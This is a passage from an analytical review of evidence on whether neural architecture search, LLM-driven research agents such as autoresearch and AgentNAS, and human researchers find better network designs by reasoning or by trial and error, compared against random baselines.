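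Outsiders also see only the models companies choose to release, and often only the scores they choose to publish. Epoch reduces the bias in published scores by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It also repeated its 2026 analysis with different rules for which models to include, and still found the acceleration. But neither step provides data on the intermediate versions that developers never release, which would show whether ability rose gradually between public models.

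## Does automated architecture search beat random sampling?

When a company releases a new model, outsiders can rarely tell how much of its improvement came from a better architecture. Neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program looks for a good design, gives cleaner evidence about how people and programs find designs, because researchers can rerun the search with random draws in place of its method. If the random draws produce equally good designs, the method adds little.

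White, Safari and colleagues (2022) describe three parts of an architecture search system in their survey, *Neural Architecture Search*. The search space is the set of designs that the program may propose. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which design to try next. The evaluation method estimates how good each design is, either by training it fully or by using a shortcut that takes less computation.

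In Google's NASNet project, researchers made many of the design decisions before the search began. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, searched for cells, small groups of operations that they stacked repeatedly to make an image classifier. The program built each cell in five steps, each time picking two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The researchers decided how the cells would stack and chose the 13 available operations from those common in earlier networks, such as convolution (sliding a small filter across the image) and pooling (replacing each patch with its largest or average value). White and colleagues put the number of possible designs at 10^35, but all of them draw on the same 13 operations and follow the same overall plan.

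### Four ways to run the search

NASNet used reinforcement learning. A network called the controller made the design choices one at a time, picking each at random according to a set of probabilities. The program trained the resulting network and measured its accuracy on images not used in training. It then adjusted the controller so that choices that led to high accuracy became more likely, and drew the next design. The search took four days on 500 GPUs.

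Evolutionary search keeps a population of trained designs instead of using a controller. The program picks a few designs at random and copies the best of them. It makes a random change to the copy, such as swapping one operation for another, then trains the copy and adds it to the population. In a successful version called regularized evolution, the program then removes the oldest design, even if it is the best. The changes are random, but the program uses earlier results to choose which design to copy.

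Local search is even simpler. The program trains every design that differs from its current best by one operation or connection, switches to the best of these, and repeats until none is an improvement.

Weight sharing mainly changes how designs are evaluated. The program trains one large network that contains every design in the search space, instead of training each design separately. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) uses a basic version. For each batch of training data, the program draws a random design, switches on only the matching parts of the large network and updates their weights. It then scores thousands of random designs with these shared weights and retrains the best one from scratch. DARTS, a popular weight-sharing method, gives each candidate operation an adjustable strength, tunes the strengths by gradient descent and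 keeps the strongest operation at each point.

Li and Talwalkar estimate that evaluating one design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, takes four GPU-hours with full training and less than a minute with weight sharing. But the shared weights are a compromise between many designs, so the scores can rank designs in the wrong order.

### What random draws can achieve

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes random search, which tests many randomly drawn designs and keeps the best, from random sampling, which returns a single random design without testing it. The expected score of random sampling is therefore the average over the search space.

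Suppose that a fraction q of the designs in a space are good enough. One draw misses them with probability 1 − q, and k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Share of designs that are good enough | Chance that 100 draws include one | Draws needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 459 |
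| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | about 4.6 million |

The formula does not include the size of the search space. Random sampling can easily find a good enough design among 10^35 if 1% of them qualify, but it can be impractical in a much smaller space where good designs are rare.

The formula also doesn't measure how much better the top designs are than the rest. If all the designs in a space perform about equally well, finding one in the top 1% is easy but brings little benefit. The formula also assumes that the program can identify a good design when it draws one, which noisy scores can prevent.

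### Comparisons with a proper random search

Zoph and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with random search on CIFAR-10, using the same amount of computing for each. The best design from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search, and its top 5 and top 25 designs were also better on average. However, the designs were trained for only 20 passes through the data before being scored, and their rankings can change with longer training. The team called random search a difficult baseline to beat and took its good performance as a sign that the search space was well constructed.

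*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search on a larger scale, using the same code for all three and testing 20,000 small models in each search. According to White and colleagues, evolution beat the other two.

Many other papers compared their methods with far fewer random designs. Li and Talwalkar point out that the paper behind ENAS, an influential weight-sharing method, compared it with a single random design. The DARTS paper used 24 random designs on CIFAR-10. By the formula, 24 draws have only a 21% chance of including a design from the top 1%.

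Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS used. They used early stopping, which trains many designs briefly, continues training the best quarter for four times as long, and repeats. This let them test more than 700 designs, enough for a 99.9% chance of drawing at least one from the top 1%. They also tried random search with weight sharing.

| Method | Designs tried | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
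|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 24 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | over 700 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | thousands, scored with shared weights | 2.92% |
| DARTS, in Li and Talwalkar's own run | not comparable | 2.78% |

Random search with early stopping closed about half of the gap between the original random baseline and DARTS, and random search with weight sharing closed nearly three-quarters of it. DARTS still had the lowest error, but its result comes from a single search, while the weight-sharing result averages six searches whose errors ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%.

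When the task was predicting words in the Penn Treebank, a collection of text, the random seed affected the results more than the choice of method did. Random search with weight sharing reached a perplexity of 55.5 (lower is better), slightly ahead of 55.9 for Li and Talwalkar's run of DARTS. When they repeated the random search with different seeds, it reached only 56.5, so a comparison based on one run of each method could have favored either. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 NAS papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

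Random search with weight sharing is only partly blind. It draws each architecture independently, but each draw trains weights that later architectures will use, so their evaluation builds on earlier work.

### Why the average design does so well

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested eight NAS methods on five image datasets, using an easier baseline than random search. For each method, they compared eight designs it had found with eight random designs from the same search space, all trained in the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched designs did worse on average than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain over the random designs was 0.69 percentage points.

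They then trained eight random designs from the DARTS search space with different training recipes. Switching from a basic recipe to one with every common trick, such as masking part of each training image and training for longer, raised accuracy by more than three points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time. A new method could therefore set a record mainly because its inventors had trained the final network better.

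Designs in the search space performed so similarly that even a perfect search would probably gain only about half a percentage point over a design picked at random. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the space. The worst scored 96.18%, the average was 97.03% and the best reached 97.56%. Some of that spread was noise. When the team trained 32 designs twice with different random seeds, only about three-quarters of the pairs of designs ranked in the same order both times.

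According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work by Christian Sciuto, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues similarly found that the search spaces of DARTS, ENAS and a third method, NAO, were so expertly engineered that any random design performed very well. In another test, Yang's team replaced the operations in the DARTS space with a deliberately poor set. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, so the team attributes the accuracy more to the human-designed structure of the cells than to the particular operations inside them.

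In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) made the wiring itself random. They generated networks using three standard recipes for random graphs, the simplest of which joins each pair of nodes with the same probability. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) describes the construction. Each node gets a number, and each connection runs from the lower-numbered node to the higher-numbered one, so that information flows forward. The network contains three random blocks of 32 nodes each, inside a fixed chain of other layers. Several variants achieved competitive accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs.

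*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites this result to support its claim that NAS "by and large does not work", which is too strong. The NASNet cell was found on CIFAR-10, and a network built from it was 1.2 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the best published human design. A NAS system can produce an excellent network even if its search strategy contributes little, because people have already filled the search space with good designs. Xie and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on better network generators. Their random wiring result is evidence that the exact connections matter less than expected, but it doesn't show that design is unimportant, because people still chose the graph recipes, the number of nodes and the chain of blocks.

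### A search space with every answer known

NAS-Bench-101 is a public table of results for all 423,624 designs in one small search space, each trained three times on CIFAR-10. Researchers can use it to measure how much a search strategy improves on random sampling. They can look up results instead of training networks, and compare the strategy's choice with the best design in the table.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, ran each search strategy 600 times. The program chose designs by their validation score, measured on images set aside for that purpose, and the researchers then checked the chosen design on separate test images.

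| Way of choosing a design | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random search, 2,000 models | 93.66% |
| Regularized evolution, 2,000 models | 93.97% |
| Highest validation score among all 423,624 designs | 94.18% |
| Highest test score in the table | 94.32% |

Evolution closed about 60% of the gap between random search and picking the design with the best validation score in the whole table. Its average advantage is reliable, but single runs varied by about a quarter of a point. If that variation is roughly bell-shaped, one run of evolution would beat one run of random search about four times in five. No method that chooses by validation score can reliably match the last row, because the score is too noisy to identify the very best design.

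Wen and colleagues did better by predicting each design's accuracy before training it. They first trained 172 random designs, or 0.04% of the space, and used the results to teach another network to estimate accuracy from a design's structure. Then they trained only the designs with the highest predictions. After training about 220 models in total, they matched the result that evolutionary search reached with 5,000. Designs in this space therefore follow regularities that a program can learn from a small sample but that random search does not use.

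Local search exploits similar regularities without a predictor. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that local search beat random search "consistently and markedly" when looking for networks that were both accurate and simple. Local search was also competitive with leading evolutionary methods over thousands of trials. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that local search could outperform many leading methods on three standard benchmarks. Noisier training created more local minima, which are designs that seem better than all their neighbours although better ones exist elsewhere. A simple local search stops when it reaches one.

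Local search works only if similar designs tend to perform similarly. Its success shows that earlier results are useful in these search spaces and that a program doesn't need a complicated strategy to use them.

### When good designs are rare

All these search spaces start from components that people already knew to be useful. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of that help. It searched for a whole learning algorithm, written as a short program with one part each for setting up the memory, making predictions and learning from each example. The building blocks were 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, with no neural-network layers and no ready-made way to compute gradients.

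To measure how rare good programs were, the team ran a long random search on linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship to data). They made the task easier by fixing the program's length and allowing only the operations that a known solution needs. Even so, only about one random program in ten million did at least as well as a standard hand-written method. With the same number of trials, evolution found acceptable programs five times as often, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

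On some simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12. At the team's top speed of 10,000 programs per second per processor core, a random search would need almost 15 years on one core for a 99% chance of finding a good program. When the data came from a small neural network instead of a straight line, random search found no solution. Evolutionary search rediscovered a two-layer network and the procedure for training it by gradient descent, although the team had again limited the operations to those that such a network needs.

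Real and colleagues explain the difference by intermediate improvements that evolution can build on. Suppose a working program needs five particular changes, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a trial. A random search that must get all five at once succeeds about once in 10 billion trials. If each change improves the score by itself, evolution can keep it and search for the next, so it needs about 100 trials per change, or 500 in total. But if the score doesn't improve until all five are in place, evolution loses this advantage. All-or-nothing scoring, which can hide a language model's gradual progress, would also hide the partial improvements that evolution needs to select.

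The team then dropped the restrictions and evolved programs from empty ones to tell two classes of small images apart. The evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network in 13 of 20 experiments. The best program scored 84.1% on the original CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network tuned with the same total computing budget.

Repeated trials suggest that the task, rather than luck, shaped what evolution produced. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs produced programs that took smaller learning steps as training went on, a standard technique. With ten times as many passes through the data, only 3 of 30 did. When there were only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced programs that added random noise inside the network, which helps prevent memorisation, compared with none of the 30 runs with 800 examples.

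The algorithms are still modest, and most of what evolution found was already known. People also shaped this search space. Programs handled one example at a time and had no loops, so the search could not discover important techniques such as convolution. The team had to analyse the evolved programs by hand to tune them for new tasks.

### Architecture search in 2026

Most of these comparisons date from 2017 to 2020 and involve networks that are tiny by current standards. By 2022, White and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning was no longer prominent in NAS and that weight sharing was among the most popular approaches. Researchers had also applied NAS to transformers, but some of those searches kept the basic design and varied settings such as the number of layers and attention heads.

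*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, a recent review by Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), favours methods that use gradients to adjust the architecture and the weights together. It reports that these methods generally find more accurate networks with less computation than methods that sample and test separate designs. This evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison because the review draws on results from existing studies, and Shukla, Sinha and Hamid are promoting their own gradient-based method. Lindauer and Hutter had warned that accuracy figures from different architecture search papers are often incomparable because the search spaces and training recipes differ.

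The old benchmarks remain in use. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) tests a new optimisation method on NAS-Bench-101 and on NAS-Bench-201, a similar table with 15,625 designs. Researchers can use these tables to compare strategies fairly and with little compute, but the tables can't show whether a strategy would find a design unlike anything in them. Some newer systems use language models to propose designs, and whether those models reason or guess is a separate question.

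### How much of the structure people supply

On the standard image tasks, people supplied most of the structure when they built the search space and the training recipe. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, and an average random architecture from the DARTS search space gives 97%. Search adds perhaps half a percentage point. That would remove about a sixth of the remaining errors, but a better training recipe can add more.

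AutoML-Zero is the clearest case in which success depended mostly on the search strategy, since random draws failed and accumulated small improvements succeeded. White and colleagues explain that a small space of hand-picked parts is easy to search but unlikely to contain anything truly new, while a space of basic operations could contain novel designs but takes much longer to search. Good results from random sampling in a carefully built space are therefore a poor guide to what a far larger search would find in an open one. Success in an open space depends on how rare good designs are and whether partial versions of them already score better.

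## Do AI agents that design architectures reason or guess?

Older architecture searches worked within a search space that people defined. A large language model can propose changes that nobody listed in advance, because it has learned from much published code and research. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. An agent that finds good designs may be reasoning from earlier results, or it may be making plausible guesses and keeping the ones that test well.

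The best-known example is autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. The agent starts with a short script that trains a small language model. It makes one change to the script, trains the model for five minutes and measures the loss in bits per byte on unseen text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous version. Then it tries another change.

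The agent does local search with a new source of changes. An older program swapped one operation for another from a list, while the agent can write a new kind of layer and avoid changes known to work badly.

A second-hand account on the site vibecodehq reports that Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements to a 12-layer model in roughly 48 hours, and that all of them also helped a 24-layer model. If so, the improvements weren't specific to the smaller model. But without another search for comparison, this doesn't show that the agent found them by reasoning.

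### Separating knowledge from feedback

A steadily falling error is weak evidence that an agent is reasoning. If one proposal in 20 helps, an agent that ignores all earlier results when choosing what to try would still keep about five improvements after 100 trials, and its progress chart would look much like that of an agent that learns.

Agents have two possible advantages over random search: prior knowledge of neural networks and the ability to use the results of earlier trials. Researchers can test how much the knowledge helps by giving the same task to a classical optimiser, which uses results but lacks that knowledge. They can test how much the results help by asking the same language model for many independent proposals without showing it any scores. Each method needs the same computing budget and the same freedom to make changes. If only the agent may adjust the training settings,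 it could beat random architectures through better settings alone.

### Classical tuning on the same task

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran nine search methods on autoresearch. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three random seeds. Most could change only 14 settings, including the number of layers, the batch size and several step sizes. The original script scored about 0.991 bits per byte.

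Two of the classical methods were TPE and CMA-ES. TPE compares the settings of good trials with those of the rest, and proposes settings more typical of the good ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards the better results.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
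| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | the whole training script | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | the whole training script | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

The stronger agent could draw on knowledge of transformers and rewrite the whole script. In 24 hours it clearly beat random search but only matched TPE, a statistical method that adjusted 14 settings. The agent's score and TPE's differed by 0.0002, while scores for the same method typically varied by about 0.002 between seeds.

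TPE beat random search because it used earlier results. Ferreira and colleagues emphasise that 56% of random search's trials ran out of memory, compared with 11% of TPE's. But failed trials ended within 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 trials to TPE's 280. With a similar number of completed trials, it achieved only about a quarter of TPE's improvement.

The smaller language models made poor use of results. The Qwen agent limited to 14 settings stayed close to its starting point and barely improved. LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how well settings will perform, ran out of memory in 48% of trials, even though the version tested had access to its earlier failures. These results are weak evidence about the best agents, because the researchers switched off Qwen's extended reasoning and did not test Opus under the same restriction.

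Centaur, the team's own hybrid, had the best average. CMA-ES makes most of the proposals, but on 30% of trials a language model receives the optimiser's state and may replace its proposal. In one case the model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. In the run that the team examined closely, the language model made 32% of the proposals but only 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to succeed than the optimiser's. When the team let Qwen3.5-27B handle 80% of trials, the average score worsened to 0.9902. CMA-ES alone reached 0.9741 in its best run. Given that result and only three seeds per method, the hybrid's lead is only suggestive.

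### Does the agent find better architectures?

Autoresearch allows an agent to change both the architecture and the training settings, so the total improvement doesn't show which mattered. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, separated the two by comparing four conditions. In the first, an agent could change anything in the training script, and in the second, an agent could change only the training settings. The third used random architectures, and the fourth kept the original design. All four used transformers with about 8.6 million parameters, trained on English text, protein sequences or SMILES strings, which describe molecules in letters and symbols.

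On English, the original design scored 1.153 bits per byte. The agent limited to training settings reached 1.147 and the unrestricted agent reached 1.123, so architecture changes accounted for about four-fifths of the gain. On SMILES, the restricted agent scored 0.581 and the unrestricted agent 0.586. This difference in final scores could be chance, but the restricted agent also found good settings significantly sooner. The differences for proteins were too small to interpret.

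The English result shows that architecture changes helped, but not that the agent chose them better than chance. Wijaya compared the unrestricted agent with random architectures by how low each search's best score stayed over 100 trials. The agent was significantly better only on SMILES. That comparison was uneven because the agent could tune the training settings, which helped most on that task, while the random designs kept the original settings. The study had three to five runs per condition, so it could have missed a real advantage on English.

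Wijaya concludes that the differences between the agent's designs came mostly from the order in which the agent happened to try things, not from what each kind of data required. All 41 of the agent's changes also worked on the other kinds of data, with a performance loss of less than 1%. The designs had looked adapted to their data because those for the same kind of sequence resembled each other more than chance would explain.

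The 1% limit is lenient, however, because the agent's total improvement was only about 2.6% on English and 1.7% on SMILES, and for proteins all four conditions were within 0.3% of each other. A change could therefore lose much of its benefit on new data and still count as transferring.

### Ten thousand experiments and an uneven comparison

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) claims much stronger evidence of reasoning. Over 27 days, agents using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Each design combined a pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers, a smaller network that follows changes over time, and training settings. The score is average precision, where 1 is perfect.

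| Source of designs | Best score after 50 trials | Best score after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Fresh random designs | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| The agents' designs in random order | 0.988 | 0.990 |

The agents lead the fresh random designs, but the lead halves between 50 and 100 trials. The agents also started with more information, because Li counts their trials only from the point when the last of four software bugs had been fixed. By then they had run more than 7,000 experiments and could see a leaderboard of the best results, while the random search had no earlier results to use.

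The last row doesn't settle whether the agents were learning either. Shuffling their designs moves some of the later ones to the front. If the agents were learning, their later designs would be better, so the shuffled list would beat the original order early on. But it could also do so by luck if they weren't learning.

Li argues that the agents did real architecture search, on the grounds that architecture explains 94% of the variation in scores. The figure falls to 50% when each architecture has the same number of experiments. Much of the effect comes from one pretrained network, V-JEPA 2, which all of the top 100 designs use. Among designs that use it, the choice of the smaller network explains only 3.5% of the variation.

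V-JEPA 2 is one of six pretrained networks in the search space, so ten random draws would have an 84% chance of including it. The agents tried only image-based networks during the first ten days, but it's unclear whether V-JEPA 2 was available to them then. Li also tested 31 random designs on a second collision dataset, where a different pretrained network did best. This shows that the best choice depends on the data, but because no agent chose the designs, it doesn't show that agents would find it.

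The records also have problems. The paper's headline score is 0.9245, well below the 0.985 in its comparison, and Li doesn't reconcile the two. A data leak affected 8,730 experiments, and adding the 3,003 counted as clean gives more than the stated total. People, not the agents, found the faults that had silently changed what many experiments tested. Li also wrote the paper from an address belonging to Orze, the software that ran the experiments, and so has an interest in the result. The study shows that agents can keep a large search running, but it is poor evidence that their reasoning works better than a fair random search.

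### When a language model draws up the search space

An agent could also choose what to search and leave the search to a simpler program. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, built AgentNAS to do this. First, a language model proposes up to 160 architectures and receives the results for each. It then divides the best one into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot. Finally, regularized evolution tests up to 160 combinations. The language model therefore defines the search space, which people did for NASNet and DARTS.

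AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, and its first-phase design alone did so on 10. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks with ten random seeds. The evolutionary phase improved results significantly on three, while average test error was slightly higher after it on the other three. When the team replaced evolution with random search in the same slots, each method did better on three of the six tasks.

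What the language model put in the slots mattered more. On CIFARTile, which asks a network to classify grids of small pictures, random search in these slots reached an error of 11.3% after 160 trials. In einspace, a much more open space of designs assembled from basic operations, the error was still 69.1% after 1,000 random trials. The first search had an advantage, because the model had already found a good design to build the slots around. But when the team started from ResNet-18, a standard network designed by people, evolutionary search in slots written by the model still cut the error to 22%, while a search of 500 designs in einspace from the same starting network reached 39%.

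The quality of the slots could also limit the search. On a task about fluid flow, one model wrote alternatives that all mixed information in the same way, so evolution had no useful variation to select from. A weaker model wrote defective alternatives for some tasks.

These comparisons show that a language model can supply much of the structure that people used to supply, but not whether it learns from results as it does so. On CIFARTile, the model's first design had an error of 69.6%, and the best after 160 trials had 11.2%. Tuning only the training settings of the first design lowered its error to 57.2%, so most of the gain came from better architectures. But the best of 160 independent proposals would also usually beat the first one. To measure how much the feedback helped, the team would have needed to run the search with the results hidden from the model.

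### What happens without the feedback

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran that kind of control on mathematics problems. They tested the approach behind AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 system, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising programs found so far. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so they used a similar open system, ShinkaEvolve, and compared it with asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best.

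With a budget of $20 per problem, the independent programs did better than ShinkaEvolve on two of nine problems, tied on two and did worse on five. A second simple method showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. It did better on four problems, tied on two and did worse on three. So on these problems, much of the performance usually credited to evolution came from the language model's prior knowledge combined with an automatic test.

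The team ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. A longer search may also gain more from feedback. On a problem about packing spheres in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while none of the $20 searches got beyond 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so it's unclear whether its method or the extra computing made the difference.

Help from people could matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where lower scores are better, every method improved the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. If one system in a comparison gets better hints or a better statement of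 the problem, its advantage can therefore come from human insight rather than a better search method.

### Adding a model of the results

If language models use feedback poorly, another program can learn from it instead. In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) added a surrogate model to autoresearch. A surrogate is a statistical model that needs little compute and learns from completed trials to predict how well an untested design will do and how uncertain that prediction is. The language model proposes a batch of candidates, and the system trains the one with the best prospect of beating the current record. When progress stalls, the language model can add new kinds of change for the surrogate to track.

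In an example run, this system lowered the error from 1.007 to 0.934 bits per byte. The ordinary agent loop levelled off at 0.977 after about 255 trials on the same type of chip. Yu and colleagues describe the system's improvement as 2.4 times larger, but they also report that a longer run without a surrogate reached about 0.956 after 875 experiments. If that run began from the same score, the system's improvement was only 1.4 times larger. Results got worse when the team removed either the surrogate's guidance or the ability to add new kinds of change.

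The largest single gain came from adding a memory for short sequences of tokens, which cut the error by 0.0275. TPE could not have found this memory in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment because none of the 14 settings there could have produced it. The ability to add options that a fixed list leaves out is the clearest advantage of language models in these studies.

Most of the options they added were already familiar to researchers. Wijaya's agent arrived at two well-established techniques. One was grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting attention heads share some of their calculations, and the other was gated layers, which learn how much of a signal to let through. Yu and colleagues list an activation function called squared ReLU among the changes, but according to Wijaya it was in the original autoresearch code. A language model trained on papers about these techniques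 doesn't need to work out from the results that they are worth trying.

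## Do human researchers find architectures by cumulative research or by trial and error?

The agents in these studies relied heavily on techniques that people had found first, and researchers disagree about how systematic that human work was. In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that machine learning "has become alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he was complaining about the growing number of tricks that worked well in practice but that nobody understood.

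Synced (2017) reports that Facebook's Yann LeCun objected. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is valuable, but argued that inventing new methods and tricks matters too. He added that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Engineers built steam engines, for example, long before anyone had worked out thermodynamics.

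Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about explanation, which is a separate question from whether the work is cumulative, because a craft can collect reliable recipes for decades without a theory of why they work.

Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) is the standard example of an architecture change that worked without a known explanation. Shazeer proposed new kinds of gated layer, in which one set of numbers controls how much of another gets through. The layers improved results on several language tests, but he offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". One of them, SwiGLU, became a standard part of language models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for the layers' success as poorly understood.

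### Most published improvements don't carry over

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested whether other published improvements were as reliable. They rebuilt dozens of modified transformers in one codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline. All but a few variants roughly matched the baseline in parameters or operations, and nearly all used the same training settings. They measured loss on unseen text, then performance on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

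Most changes did not help meaningfully. Of the 51 variants, 15 ended with a lower loss than the baseline, and five of those were versions of the gated layer. SwiGLU cut the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. The successful changes were mostly small adjustments, changes that made the model bigger or slower, or ideas from the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer, which a search program had evolved from the original transformer, had a slightly higher loss than the baseline.

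Poor tuning could explain some of the failures. The team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer and reduced its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. Coding errors are a less likely explanation, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. This standard is demanding, but developers need changes that meet it when tuning a large model is too expensive.

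Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model on 12 practical tests and trained the baseline with three random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance. Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt and seven made no clear difference. Only two of the gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and one of those two changes repeatedly failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Even two may be too many, because three baseline runs give only a rough measure of chance variation.

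Loss sometimes predicted test accuracy poorly. Replacing attention's usual weighting function with a simpler one, the sigmoid, raised the loss by 2.4% but cut average test accuracy by 16 percentage points. A researcher who compared designs by loss alone could have kept the sigmoid.

### The view that compute comes first

Another view is that ideas are plentiful and progress depends on having enough compute to try them. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that progress in AI keeps pace with researchers' access to faster computers. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise, in fields from chess to speech recognition. The writer Gwern Branwen similarly argues that cheap compute lets people run the many trials needed to make an old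 idea work.

If this is right, some ideas should fail on small models and succeed on large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training models on human feedback and training them to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4. Researchers could have had both ideas earlier and been unable to show that they worked.

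This is a good explanation of when ideas succeed but a weaker one of how people choose what to try, because cheap compute helps someone testing a reasoned hypothesis as much as someone guessing.

### From recurrent networks to the transformer

The history of the transformer is the best case for cumulative research, because each step addressed a known fault in the one before. Recurrent networks process text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. In early versions, the summary quickly lost information about earlier tokens. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which uses gates to control what the summary keeps.

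By 2014, researchers were using such networks for translation. One network compressed the whole source sentence into a fixed-size list of numbers, and another produced the translation from that list. This worked badly for long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which let the second network use every word of the source and give more weight to the most relevant ones.

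Recurrence still made training slow, because the network had to finish one token before starting the next. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed recurrence and kept attention. Their transformer could process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. They also used residual connections, a technique from image recognition that lets information skip past a layer. Later researchers moved the transformer's normalisation step, which rescales the numbers inside the network, earlier in each layer because training then worked better.

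This account makes the sequence look more orderly than it was, because it leaves out the rival designs that led nowhere. But the steps do depend on each other, since nobody could have removed everything except attention before attention existed.

### Carrying results from small models to large ones

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to reuse good training settings from a small network on a large one. They started from an explanation of why the best step size normally changes with the network's width.

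Take a unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of n. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a common form of gradient descent, each weight moves by about the step size η at every update. If the inputs are around 1 in size, then

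change in the unit's output ≈ η × n

A step size of 0.001 changes the output by about 1 when there are 1,000 inputs and by about 4 when there are 4,000, so a step size that suited the narrower network makes the wider one overshoot. Dividing the step size of the inner layers by the number of inputs, with matching adjustments to the starting weights and the output layer, corrects this. An update then has a similar effect at every width, and the best setting stays roughly the same.

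Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as the training run. The researchers predicted good settings from an understood mechanism, which alchemists could not do. But like a scaling-law forecast, the method only covers larger versions of an existing design.

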